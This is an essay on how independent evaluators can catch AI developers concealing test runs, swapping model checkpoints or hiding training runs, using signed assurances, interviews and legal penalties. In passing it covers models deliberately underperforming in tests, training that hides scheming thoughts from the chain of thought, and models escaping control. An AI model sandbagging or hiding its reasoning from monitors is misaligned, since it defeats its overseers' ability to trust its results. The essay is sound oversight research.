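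That is plausible. The pilot gave METR more direct access to non-public information than previous outside evaluations had, from four competing companies at once. But nobody offered the companies tougher terms to see whether they would refuse. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This may have been truer in May than by the autumn, when developers had publicly promised to use outside evaluators and needed credible ones.

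Anthropic's terms for the embedded METR team, which it announced in October, are the best of the three on publication. Сизов (2026) summarises them in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

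This suggests that pilots that developers can easily accept can lead to stronger terms later, though the summer's incidents had also increased the pressure on developers. Redactions can still remove a lot, as they did from METR's October assessment. The exception for privileged material also needs care, since a developer could try to protect an embarrassing discussion by copying in a lawyer. The reviewer should be free to publish the number of redactions and the category of each.

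A reviewer may be able to publish criticism without being free to publish everything it finds. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR published both its original review and a version updated to reflect Anthropic's planned changes, and recommended that people read the original. Anthropic didn't block this criticism, even if it had the power to. But a developer with a veto could allow complaints about its reasoning and still block evidence that it lied.

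### When the developer refuses

Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified audit opinions, a financial auditor whose client withholds evidence first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board, or whoever else oversees management, and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there isn't one, and the missing evidence could materially affect only one part of the accounts, the auditor qualifies the opinion, approving the accounts "except for" that part. If the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor resigns if that is legal and practicable, and otherwise declines to give an opinion.

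An AI reviewer could copy this almost unchanged. If a developer won't show the computing records in case C, the reviewer might say that its conclusions don't cover undisclosed training runs. But an undisclosed model could undermine most claims about the developer's overall risk, so giving no overall conclusion would often be more honest.

Adverse inference means treating an unjustified refusal to share evidence as a sign that the evidence is unfavourable. Courts sometimes allow it when one side in a case destroys or withholds evidence. It goes further than an auditor declining to give an opinion, which isn't a finding that the accounts are false. A refusal is weaker evidence the more often honest developers would refuse too.

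Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that some records are unfavourable. A developer with unfavourable records would refuse to show them 60% of the time, and one with harmless records would refuse 10% of the time, perhaps to protect trade secrets. After a refusal, the chance that the records are unfavourable is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

If developers with harmless records refused half the time, the same calculation would give only 23%. These figures are invented, but they show why the contract should list the acceptable grounds for refusal and offer ways around them, such as letting one reviewer read the records on the company's premises. An honest developer then has little reason to refuse, so a refusal is stronger evidence of concealment. The reviewer should still report it as a refusal and explain the inference separately, because even 60% leaves a 40% chance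 that the developer had nothing to hide.

### When the evidence conflicts

Under ISA 240, auditors have to investigate when managers give them inconsistent answers. If they find a misstatement that may be fraudulent, they have to reconsider how much they can rely on what managers have told them elsewhere, since a fraud is unlikely to be an isolated event. They report their suspicions to a suitable level of management, or to the board if senior managers may be involved, and check whether the law requires them to tell an outside authority.

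A contract for an AI safety review could include a similar rule with three steps:

1. **Ask.** The reviewer saves copies of the conflicting evidence, then puts the question in writing to whoever made the original statement. The reviewer need not reveal how the conflict came to light. The developer has five working days to answer.
2. **Seek a second source.** The reviewer checks the answer, however convincing, against evidence that the person who gave it does not control, such as a backup, a supplier's bill or an employee in another department.
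3. **Report.** If the conflict remains, the reviewer takes it to the independent members of the board and describes it in the published report, alongside the developer's explanation. The developer may redact protected details but not the existence of the conflict. If the evidence suggests that somebody lied, the reviewer rechecks everything else that rests on that person's word.

If the conflict points to an immediate danger, the reviewer goes straight to the board and any regulator with the power to act.

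Suppose the reviewer in case A finds the log of the run that scored 46% and asks about it. The developer answers that a bug inflated the score. The reviewer then looks for a bug report from around the time of the run and asks an engineer on another team to reproduce the fault. If the bug report was written the day after the reviewer asked, the explanation looks much weaker.

The rule should also be fair to developers who make honest mistakes, as Anthropic did in 2025 in its first answer about the chain of thought. Under this rule, METR would still have checked the corrected answer, but would not have had to accuse anyone of lying. Each check takes staff time on both sides, so the reviewer should use the full procedure only for conflicts that could change a conclusion.

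### The White House accord and the proposals to embed evaluators

Few of these terms appear in the promise that the largest American developers made to the White House on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the two-page accord, each company should have four layers of control:

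- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the other three.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. The companies promise to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This leaves each company to choose its own evaluator, and the published wording has no terms for payment, access, publication or refusals. An evaluator could confirm that every monitor works without asking whether the company has disclosed all its models. The board committee is useful, though, because it gives a reviewer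 somebody above the managers to report to. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It creates no new legal requirements.

The US government already tests models by agreement with their developers. NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, says developers often give its AI centre, CAISI, models with reduced or removed safeguards so that officials can look for national security risks. This helps officials measure a model's abilities, but a developer could still send them the wrong checkpoint.

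Several proposals would put evaluators inside the companies by law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would use government evaluators. A California bill, the Assure Act, would use third-party auditors instead (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Evaluators with a legal right to be there would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill. That dependence is the main weakness of METR's position. But government evaluators might be less free to publish. In August the White House decided to keep its framework for vetting new models secret, according to Forlini (2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

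Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

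A dishonest developer could exploit that deadline, because the clock starts only when the assessment is complete, and the developer can delay that by answering questions slowly. The duty also covers imminent dangers, such as a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, so an evaluator who caught the company lying about something less urgent might not have to report it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has agreed to revise the draft after safety advocates raised a different objection, that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. A revised version could start the clock when the evaluator first finds the danger, and add a duty to report any serious deception.

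## Signed assurances

Being allowed to ask questions is of little use unless the reviewer asks the right ones and gets the answers in writing. A signed assurance is a written statement by the developer that a specific fact is true, which the reviewer then relies on. Signed assurances help against omissions, although a dishonest developer could still sign a false one. If the reviewer in case A asks the developer to sign a statement that it ran the hacking test only once, the developer has to disclose the other four runs, refuse to sign, or lie.

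A signature also makes a particular person responsible for the answer. Without one, a company can blame a false answer on confusion between departments, and it may be true that nobody checked it. A person who must sign has a reason to ask colleagues whether the answer is right. A precise statement helps the reviewer decide where to look. For example, if the company claims there was only one test run, the reviewer can check the log.

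Financial auditors have used such statements for decades. Under ISA 580, the international standard on written representations, managers state in writing that they have given the auditor all relevant information and recorded every transaction. They date the letter as close as practical to the date of the auditor's report. If they won't make these statements, the auditor declines to give an opinion. The letter is never enough evidence on its own, so the auditor still has to check its claims.

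### METR's checklist

METR first used what it calls an assurance checklist in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test and monitoring results were not misleading. METR then asked Anthropic to say whether it could confirm each of ten assumptions about Claude Opus 4 and to explain each answer briefly. METR has published the questions but not Anthropic's answers. The table groups the questions by subject and adds the kind of record that could prove an answer false.

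| Subject | What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | Records that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reductions in ability | Nobody trained or modified the model in a way meant to silently weaken abilities relevant to the company's risk thresholds, or likely to do so. Nobody saw the model deliberately do badly in tests at any point in training, and monitoring should have caught it if it had | Training settings and data; monitoring alerts from earlier checkpoints |
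| Unusual computation | The model does not do especially large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next, where it could reason unseen | Design documents; measurements of computing use |
| Training on the chain of thought | Training did not directly reward the chain of thought for being readable or winning approval, or penalise it for containing thoughts about scheming, deception or cheating | The code that calculates rewards; samples of what the graders saw |
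| Withheld information | The model has no surprising features that METR doesn't know about. There is no known reason why its test results would be particularly misleading, and METR has everything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous its autonomous abilities could be | Unreported test results; research memos |
| Access equal to internal use | METR's access is good enough to get roughly the best performance seen inside the company, with no special tools or settings held back. METR sees the raw chain of thought, not a summary | Internal scores; the tools and settings that staff use |

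METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, and later tested those answers in an interview. Sharing the answers with staff is an easy precaution. If a company lies about something many of its staff know, each of them can recognize the lie.

The wording is often loose, though. Several items depend on what is "known", and one department of a large company can know something that another doesn't, as happened at OpenAI with its agents' message board. All ten items concern the model under review, and none covers whether the company has other models.

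In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a table that matched its key assumptions with summaries of what OpenAI had told it. OpenAI stated, for instance, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and was assuming they were true. It estimated that the model could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. If OpenAI had withheld a much better set of tools, that estimate could have been far too low. The table lets readers see that the estimate depends on OpenAI's statements, which is a good reason to publish at least a summary of such assurances.

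Assurances also go out of date. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to key claims from the questionnaire METR had used in its pilot *Frontier Risk Report*. Updating old answers saves work, but the developer needs to check each one again for the new model.

### The answer that Anthropic corrected

The checklist's best-documented success came in 2025, when METR prompted Anthropic to correct its answer that training put negligible pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes the correction, in which Anthropic conceded that training had probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic also said there had been internal miscommunications that "became clear only in response to questions from METR".

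METR cited the correction to support its main objection, which concerned reasoning that Opus 4 might never write down. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that their work with the reviewers had supported changes to training meant to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

METR caught an honest mistake here. A dishonest company could have stuck to its first answer, and METR would have had no training records to check it against.

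Even an honest company may be unable to give a reliable answer. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two technical errors that let the systems grading a model's work see its chain of thought. One affected a tiny share of Opus 4.6's training. The other affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, as well as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. METR put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic for its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Opus 4.6. The review doesn't mention the larger error, which Anthropic disclosed later. If Anthropic hadn't yet found the error, a signed statement that it knew of no such training would have been truthful but useless.

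A statement about what somebody checked would have been more useful. Redwood thinks that a person who read 100 random samples of what the graders saw would probably have caught the larger error, provided they knew what to look for. If 8% of samples are affected, the chance that a random 100 include at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. But the smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding it.

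OpenAI made similar mistakes and found them itself by scanning its past training runs with an automated system it had built. It concluded that the damage was probably slight. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed, but said the evidence was "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumed that OpenAI would report selectively in order to persuade. For example, OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much training it does, which is commercially sensitive. The reviewer considered this the most important missing fact.

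### Rewriting a vague assurance

In one item, METR asks the developer to confirm that there are no known reasons to think the model's test results would be particularly misleading, beyond what everybody knows about such tests. A lie about this would be very hard to prove, because the reviewer would have to show that somebody knew of a reason, that it wasn't common knowledge, and that the results were "particularly" misleading rather than just misleading.

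For the hacking test in case A, the reviewer could ask for something like this instead:

> Between 1 September and 30 November 2026, the company ran the hacking test on Model X once. This counts every checkpoint of the model and every version of the prompts and tools. It includes any run that staff stopped early or considered faulty. On 1 December I had the job records of all our test servers searched for other runs, and there were none. If I learn of another, I will tell the reviewer within two working days.
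>
> Signed by the head of evaluations, 2 December 2026

The developer in case A can't sign this honestly. It can't exclude the other four runs by arguing that they used different tools or that a bug inflated the 46% score. A job record from any of those runs would refute the statement, and so might a colleague's message mentioning a score of 38%. The sentence about the search also makes it harder for the head of evaluations to claim not to have known about the runs, because if nobody searched the records, that sentence is false too.

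The date of a signature matters because reviews take time. Anthropic finalised its pilot report (2025) on 26 October, but the evidence cutoff was 20 August. A developer could learn a good deal in those nine weeks, so the reviewer needs a new signature from the developer just before publishing.

Exact statements also give honest developers a place to admit exceptions. In the 2026 review, Anthropic told METR that its automated scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had done a basic human check of those tasks, and they didn't seem more worrying than the rest. METR became less concerned as a result. A vaguer statement, such as "We scanned our training tasks", would have sounded better but left out the tasks the scan missed.

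In the same review, METR challenged Anthropic's claim that none of 16 employees surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic had also published that five of the 16 first gave more positive answers and changed them after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. It could raise this objection because Anthropic's claim included a number that METR could compare with another record.

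Exact assurances take work because somebody has to search the servers, and lawyers will want to add "to the best of our knowledge" to every line. A reviewer should therefore ask for them only on facts that could change its conclusions, and accept the lawyers' phrase only if the statement also describes the search.

### What a false signature risks

California's SB 53 is the law that most closely fits a false safety assurance. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers of the largest models may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it seems to cover a private letter to a reviewer.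 The word "misleading" may also cover some omissions, such as reporting the lowest of five scores as if it were the only one.

The penalties are light. Only large developers face them, only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and exempted a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

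That exemption would probably protect a mistake like Anthropic's first answer about the chain of thought, as it should, but it also gives a liar a defence. An exact signed statement weakens that defence, because it's hard to call a statement reasonable when the signatory claimed to have searched records that plainly contradict it.

Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

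The European Union can impose far larger fines. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. This includes omissions, and the provider can be liable for negligence as well as intent. But the rule covers only information given to the Commission, so a developer that lied to a private reviewer such as METR would break it only if it repeated the lie when the Commission asked.

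In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, meaning statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. This may not cover a private letter to a reviewer, but it may cover an advertisement that boasts of the resulting review. Even then, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It has to get an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

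Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. A manager who knowingly signs a false assurance for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, therefore takes a personal risk that they wouldn't take by sending the same letter to METR.

### When a penalty deters

A developer that cares only about money has a reason to be honest if

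p × F > G,

where p is the chance that it is caught and punished, F is the penalty and G is what it gains by lying.

Suppose a false assurance lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million. (The figures here are invented, except for the legal maximums.) A single $1 million fine in California would not deter it even if punishment were certain. If the chance of punishment were 20%, the fine would deter only lies worth less than $200,000. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be about $600 million, so a chance of punishment just over 8% would be enough to deter the lie. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the developer expected to be fined a tenth of that, the chance would have to be above 83%.

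A better reviewer can raise p, but can't make up for a fine that is smaller than the gain. However, a company caught lying also loses customers, staff and goodwill, whether or not anybody fines it. If d is the detection probability, R is the cost of exposure and c is the chance of a penalty after exposure, honesty pays when

d × (R + c × F) > G.

If exposure would cost the developer $400 million, a 12.5% chance of detection would be enough to deter the same lie, even without a fine. So the reviewer's freedom to publish probably matters more than California's penalty. But nobody knows the true value of R, and a company racing its competitors might decide to accept the embarrassment.

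The incentives are different for the person who signs. The head of evaluations might get a $100,000 bonus if the model is released early, but lose $2 million in future earnings if the lie is discovered. Lying would then lose them money on average if the chance of exposure were above 5%. This is a good reason to have a named person sign, preferably one who doesn't own a large share of the company.

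### Executives who certify their accounts

The closest precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company to certify that, as far as they know, each quarterly and annual report contains no materially untrue statement or misleading omission. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

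Researchers have disagreed about how much investors learned from these signatures. Shortly before the Act, the US securities regulator ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that share prices barely reacted to whether a company's head had certified. But Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that banks' shares rose when their chiefs certified. Outsiders find banks unusually hard to value, which may be why investors learned more from certification there. If so, sworn statements might also be informative at an AI company. Neither study shows whether certification made executives more truthful.

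*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies increasingly inflated their reported profits through accounting estimates until 2002, and did so less afterwards. But they did more of it through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed a lot else at the same time, including the oversight of auditors, so the signatures may not have caused either change.

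An AI developer could adapt in the same way. Managers who are afraid to sign a false statement about test results could instead weaken the elicitation and truthfully certify the resulting low score. The reviewer would need a separate assurance about how hard the testers tried.

The first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rules was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had committed a huge accounting fraud. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy maintained that they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. It is easier for a chief executive to disown a signature if he can claim that subordinates hid the truth. Many companies therefore ask lower-level managers to sign for their own parts of the accounts before the chief executive signs for the whole. An AI safety reviewer could likewise ask the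 people who ran the tests or the training to sign for their own work.

### Cases A, B and C

Signed assurances are most useful in case A. Some of METR's items would already make the developer uncomfortable, since it would have to deny holding back any prompts or tools that improve the model's performance. If it also had to sign the exact statement about the number of runs, it couldn't hide the other four without lying. But about three people know about those runs, and if the developer picks someone else to sign, that person could sign a false statement without lying. Whoever ran the tests should therefore sign too, and if all the signatories are willing to lie, the reviewer needs the logs.

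In case B, an assurance adds little because the developer is already lying about which checkpoint the reviewer is using, and one more false statement isn't a big step for the same engineer and manager. The reviewer should still ask the engineer to sign a statement that the checkpoint behind the interface is the one in use, because an engineer who would quietly change a server setting on request might balk at signing a false statement about it.

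The developer in case C could answer all ten items on METR's 2025 checklist truthfully, because none of them concerns other models. If a reviewer asked for a signed, complete list of training runs above an agreed size, the developer would have to sign a false list to hide its secret run. If the reviewer also insisted that all employees be able to read the list, dozens of them would see that a run was missing, and any one of them could expose the lie by telling the reviewer.

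## Interviewing employees and comparing their accounts

An employee can expose a deception in an interview without knowing about it, so a reviewer doesn't have to wait for someone to notice a false statement and report it. For example, an engineer who spent the spring on the hidden training run in case C may never have seen the list that omits it, and might mention the run as readily as any other work.

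### Setting up the interviews

The reviewer needs interviewees whom the company has neither chosen nor rehearsed. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Ask for a list of everyone on the relevant teams, including contractors and people who recently left or changed jobs, and choose names at random. Interviewees can then say who else worked on a project, which helps to show whether the list is complete.
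2. Keep interviewees from seeing the company's answers. Someone who has read them knows what the company would like to hear.
3. Interview each person alone, without managers or company lawyers. Finish within a day or two, so that early interviewees have little time to brief the others.
4. Put the same factual questions to everyone. Two honest people can disagree about whether a test was thorough, but if one remembers a single run and the other remembers five, somebody is wrong.
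5. Compare the answers with one another, with the company's signed assurances and with records such as logs.

A reviewer can interview employees before they have seen the company's answers, then have the company show those answers to all staff.

Questions for the three test cases might look like this:

| Case | Question for every interviewee | Answer that would need explaining |
|---|---|---|
| A | How many times did your team run the hacking test this autumn, and with which tools? | Any number above one, or a tool that the developer's report doesn't mention |
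| B | Which version of the model do you use now, and what can it do that the last one couldn't? | A date or an ability that doesn't fit the model behind the reviewer's interface |
| C | Which large training runs have you worked on or heard about this year? | A run that isn't on the developer's list |

These questions are deliberately dull. An interviewer who asks whether anyone hid a training run tells the company what the reviewer suspects.

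Employees may give conflicting answers without lying. For example, two engineers may report different numbers of runs because only one of them counted a run that crashed after ten minutes. The reviewer should ask both what they counted, then look for a record that resolves the difference.

### METR's single interview

In 2025, after reading Anthropic's answers to its checklist, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, to check for possible misrepresentation. Anthropic posted an open call in Slack for volunteers who knew the subject, and let METR contact them and other employees privately to arrange one-on-one interviews. By the time METR published its review, it had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial conflict with the company's answers.

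Being allowed to approach people who had not volunteered was valuable, because an employee with something to hide can ignore an open call, and an enthusiastic supporter of the company may be the first to reply. Private contact also makes it harder for managers to find out who has talked to the reviewer.

A single interview can refute a company's answers more easily than it can confirm them. If the employee had described training that penalised the model for thoughts about cheating, METR would have had a serious lead. But an employee who confirms its answers may not know what the company is hiding.

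### How many interviews are enough

Suppose 5 of a company's 200 employees know about a deception, and the reviewer interviews 10 employees at random. The chance of meeting at least one of the 5 is

1 − C(195, 10) / C(200, 10) ≈ 23%,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. If all 5 work in a team of 20 and the reviewer picks the 10 interviewees from that team, the chance is

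1 − C(15, 10) / C(20, 10) ≈ 98%.

To have a 90% chance of meeting one of them, the reviewer would have to interview 74 people from the whole company but only 7 from the team.

Reviewers need to meet somebody who knows, and that person also has to speak up. The table shows how the chances fall if each of the 5 would speak up with a probability of 50% or 10%.

| Interviews | Chance of meeting someone who knows | Chance that someone speaks up, if each would half the time | The same, if each would one time in ten |
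|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from all 200 staff | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| 10 from all 200 staff | 23% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 1 from the team of 20 | 25% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 from the team of 20 | 98% | 78% | 23% |

One interview in the right team therefore provides about as much evidence as ten spread across the company, but that still isn't much. If a reviewer initially thought there was a 10% chance of a deception like this, and half of those who knew about it would say so, one interview in the right team that revealed nothing would lower the estimate to about 9%. Ten such interviews would lower it to about 2%.

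The reviewer can usually identify which team to focus on by asking who would have to know about the deception. If a test result is being concealed, the people who run the tests would have to know. But a developer that expects this could move the work elsewhere, so the reviewer should reserve a few interviews for other departments.

Ten one-hour interviews would take about ten hours of the company's time. The reviewer would need longer, perhaps two weeks, to prepare the questions, write up the answers and check them against records.

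### Spotting a lie

Some interviewees will lie, and the reviewer probably won't be able to tell from their manner. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had only a brief encounter to go on, and no special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

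Suppose that one interviewee in ten is lying, and that the reviewer is as good as the average judge in those experiments. If the reviewer thinks a particular person is lying, the chance that this is correct is

(0.1 × 0.47) / (0.1 × 0.47 + 0.9 × 0.39) ≈ 12%.

It was 10% before the interview, so the reviewer's impression has added almost nothing.

Judging employees by their manner could also be unfair to honest staff. Bond and DePaulo found that people seem more deceptive when they have a strong motive to be believed, as an engineer worried about losing a job would. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that judges strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, so a truthful but muddled answer may count against an employee. Even people who knew which verbal cues were accurate were no better at recognising lies, though they were modestly better at recognising true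 statements, according to *I Told You So!* (2026).

### Holding back evidence

A reviewer who already has some evidence can detect lies better by withholding it at first, because a liar who doesn't know what evidence the interviewer has is more likely to contradict it. *Detecting Deception Via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence* (Hartwig et al., 2005) describes an experiment in which 116 observers judged 58 suspects. The observers were right 42.9% of the time when the interviewer disclosed the evidence early and 61.7% of the time when the interviewer disclosed it late. With late disclosure, they recognised 67.6% of the lies.

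The interviewer lets the employee give a free account, then brings in the evidence late and a little at a time. The interviewer doesn't have to be good at reading people, because anybody can see when the account and the evidence disagree. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, compared this method with the other main ways of detecting lies from what people say, and considered it by far the most promising one for human interviewers.

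Suppose the reviewer in case A has found the log of the run that scored 46%. Before showing the log to the head of evaluations, the reviewer asks them to describe all the testing, then asks whether anyone tried other tools, and then whether anyone ran the test in the week of the log. This gives someone who forgot the run, or dismissed it as faulty, three chances to mention it, while someone hiding it has to deny it three times or change their story. The reviewer should do this before putting any question about the conflict in writing, since a written question would give the company time to agree on an answer.

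Research supports this method, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2021), in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually. But they saw signs that small studies had distorted the results, and urged considerable caution about the size of some effects. Innocent people contradict the evidence too, so Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further. Reviewers can use the method only if they have evidence to hold back.

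### Asking unexpected questions

People who plan to lie tend to prepare for the obvious questions. Vrij and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some of the pairs were lying. The interviewer questioned each person separately, starting with predictable questions. The interviewer then asked questions that liars were unlikely to have prepared for, about where things were and the order of events, and asked each person to draw the layout of the restaurant. The researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of the participants by how well the two partners' answers to the unexpected questions matched, and the drawings were particularly informative.

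Later results are less encouraging. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, recruited 120 students. Half did an errand carrying box files across a university campus, and the other half pretended to have done it. Even with unexpected questions, the ten interviewers did no better than chance at telling who was lying. People who later read the transcripts did better when the interview contained unexpected questions, especially about place and time.

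Parkhouse and Ormerod also describe a dispute about the wider family of methods that make lying mentally harder. One analysis of past experiments put the accuracy of these methods at 71%, against 56% for ordinary interviews. Critics pointed out that the analysis had mixed human judgments with statistical classifications of coded transcripts. When they separated the two, the human judgments were right 62% of the time and the statistical classifications 78%.

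It makes sense for the reviewer to record the interviews, with the interviewees' consent, and have a colleague who wasn't in the room compare the transcripts. The reviewer's own impression during the conversation deserves much less weight than that comparison.

A bigger problem with applying this research to a safety review is that the liars in these experiments had to invent an event, whereas an employee in case A only has to leave something out. That employee did carry out the run that scored 22% and can truthfully describe it in any amount of detail. Unexpected questions are more promising in case B, where the engineer and the manager have to make up a story about how they gave the reviewer the current model. The reviewer could ask each of them separately to draw the route from the interface to the server and to say who chose the checkpoint and when. But two honest people might also disagree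 about a conversation they had three months ago.

### Coaching, loyalty, shares and fear

Companies often prepare employees for interviews, and a lawyer can reasonably remind an engineer not to reveal trade secrets. Preparation becomes coaching when the lawyer suggests what to say or advises staff to volunteer nothing beyond the exact question. The reviewer can ask every interviewee who prepared them and what they read beforehand. If several people describe the same test in the same unusual words, the reviewer should ask them where the wording came from.

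Loyalty is harder to deal with because it may be sincere. Some employees believe their company is more careful than its rivals, and might reason that exposing it would help a worse company get ahead. They may also like the colleagues they would be exposing.

Many employees own shares in the developer, which gives them a financial reason to hide gaming. An engineer who has $3 million in shares and expects a scandal to lower the price by 10% would expect to lose $300,000 by revealing it. The reviewer can't remove this incentive, but can include some contractors and junior staff, who are likely to own fewer shares.

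Employees may also fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Before the interviews start, the company should release employees in writing from any duty that would stop them from answering, and promise not to punish them for their answers. Random selection also gives interviewees some protection, because nobody can accuse them of seeking out the reviewer.

Anonymity protects employees less when few people know the secret. If the reviewer in case A published an employee's remark about a second set of tools, the company would have only about three suspects. The reviewer should use such a remark to find a log or message that confirms it, then cite that record in the report instead of the remark. Citing the record protects the employee and provides stronger evidence.

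These pressures also affect the calculation. The one-half chance that someone speaks up is only a guess, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently. If a manager has asked all five to keep quiet, or if all five stand to lose a lot of money, they will probably make the same choice. Ten interviews might then be hardly better than one.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

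A company might offer the results of its own staff survey instead of letting a reviewer interview employees. Anthropic relied mainly on such a survey in its February 2026 risk report, because its models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests to be informative. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months.

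METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) describes how Anthropic sent direct messages to the five respondents who had first chosen something other than the lowest-risk answer, asking them to clarify. Anthropic concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The missing answer that Anthropic counted as a "no" was from one of these five. The company told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

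METR considered the reported result inaccurate. It thought Anthropic should have said that one participant did not answer directly and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

METR did not accuse Anthropic of intending to deceive anyone. Anthropic itself had supplied the details that METR criticised. METR had no reason to think that the follow-up conversations had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of them. METR also agreed that the risk was very low. It based this partly on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, months after the model's release, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

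A company that wanted a reassuring result could get one without asking anybody to lie, by following up only on the inconvenient answers. Suppose three people misread a question and answer too high, while three others misread it and answer too low. If the company follows up only on the high answers, it corrects half the mistakes and the average ends up too low.

The company also chooses the survey's wording. Anthropic began its survey by telling staff that the survey was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a higher level on the company's risk scale. The crucial question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this framing could nudge people to understate what the model could do.

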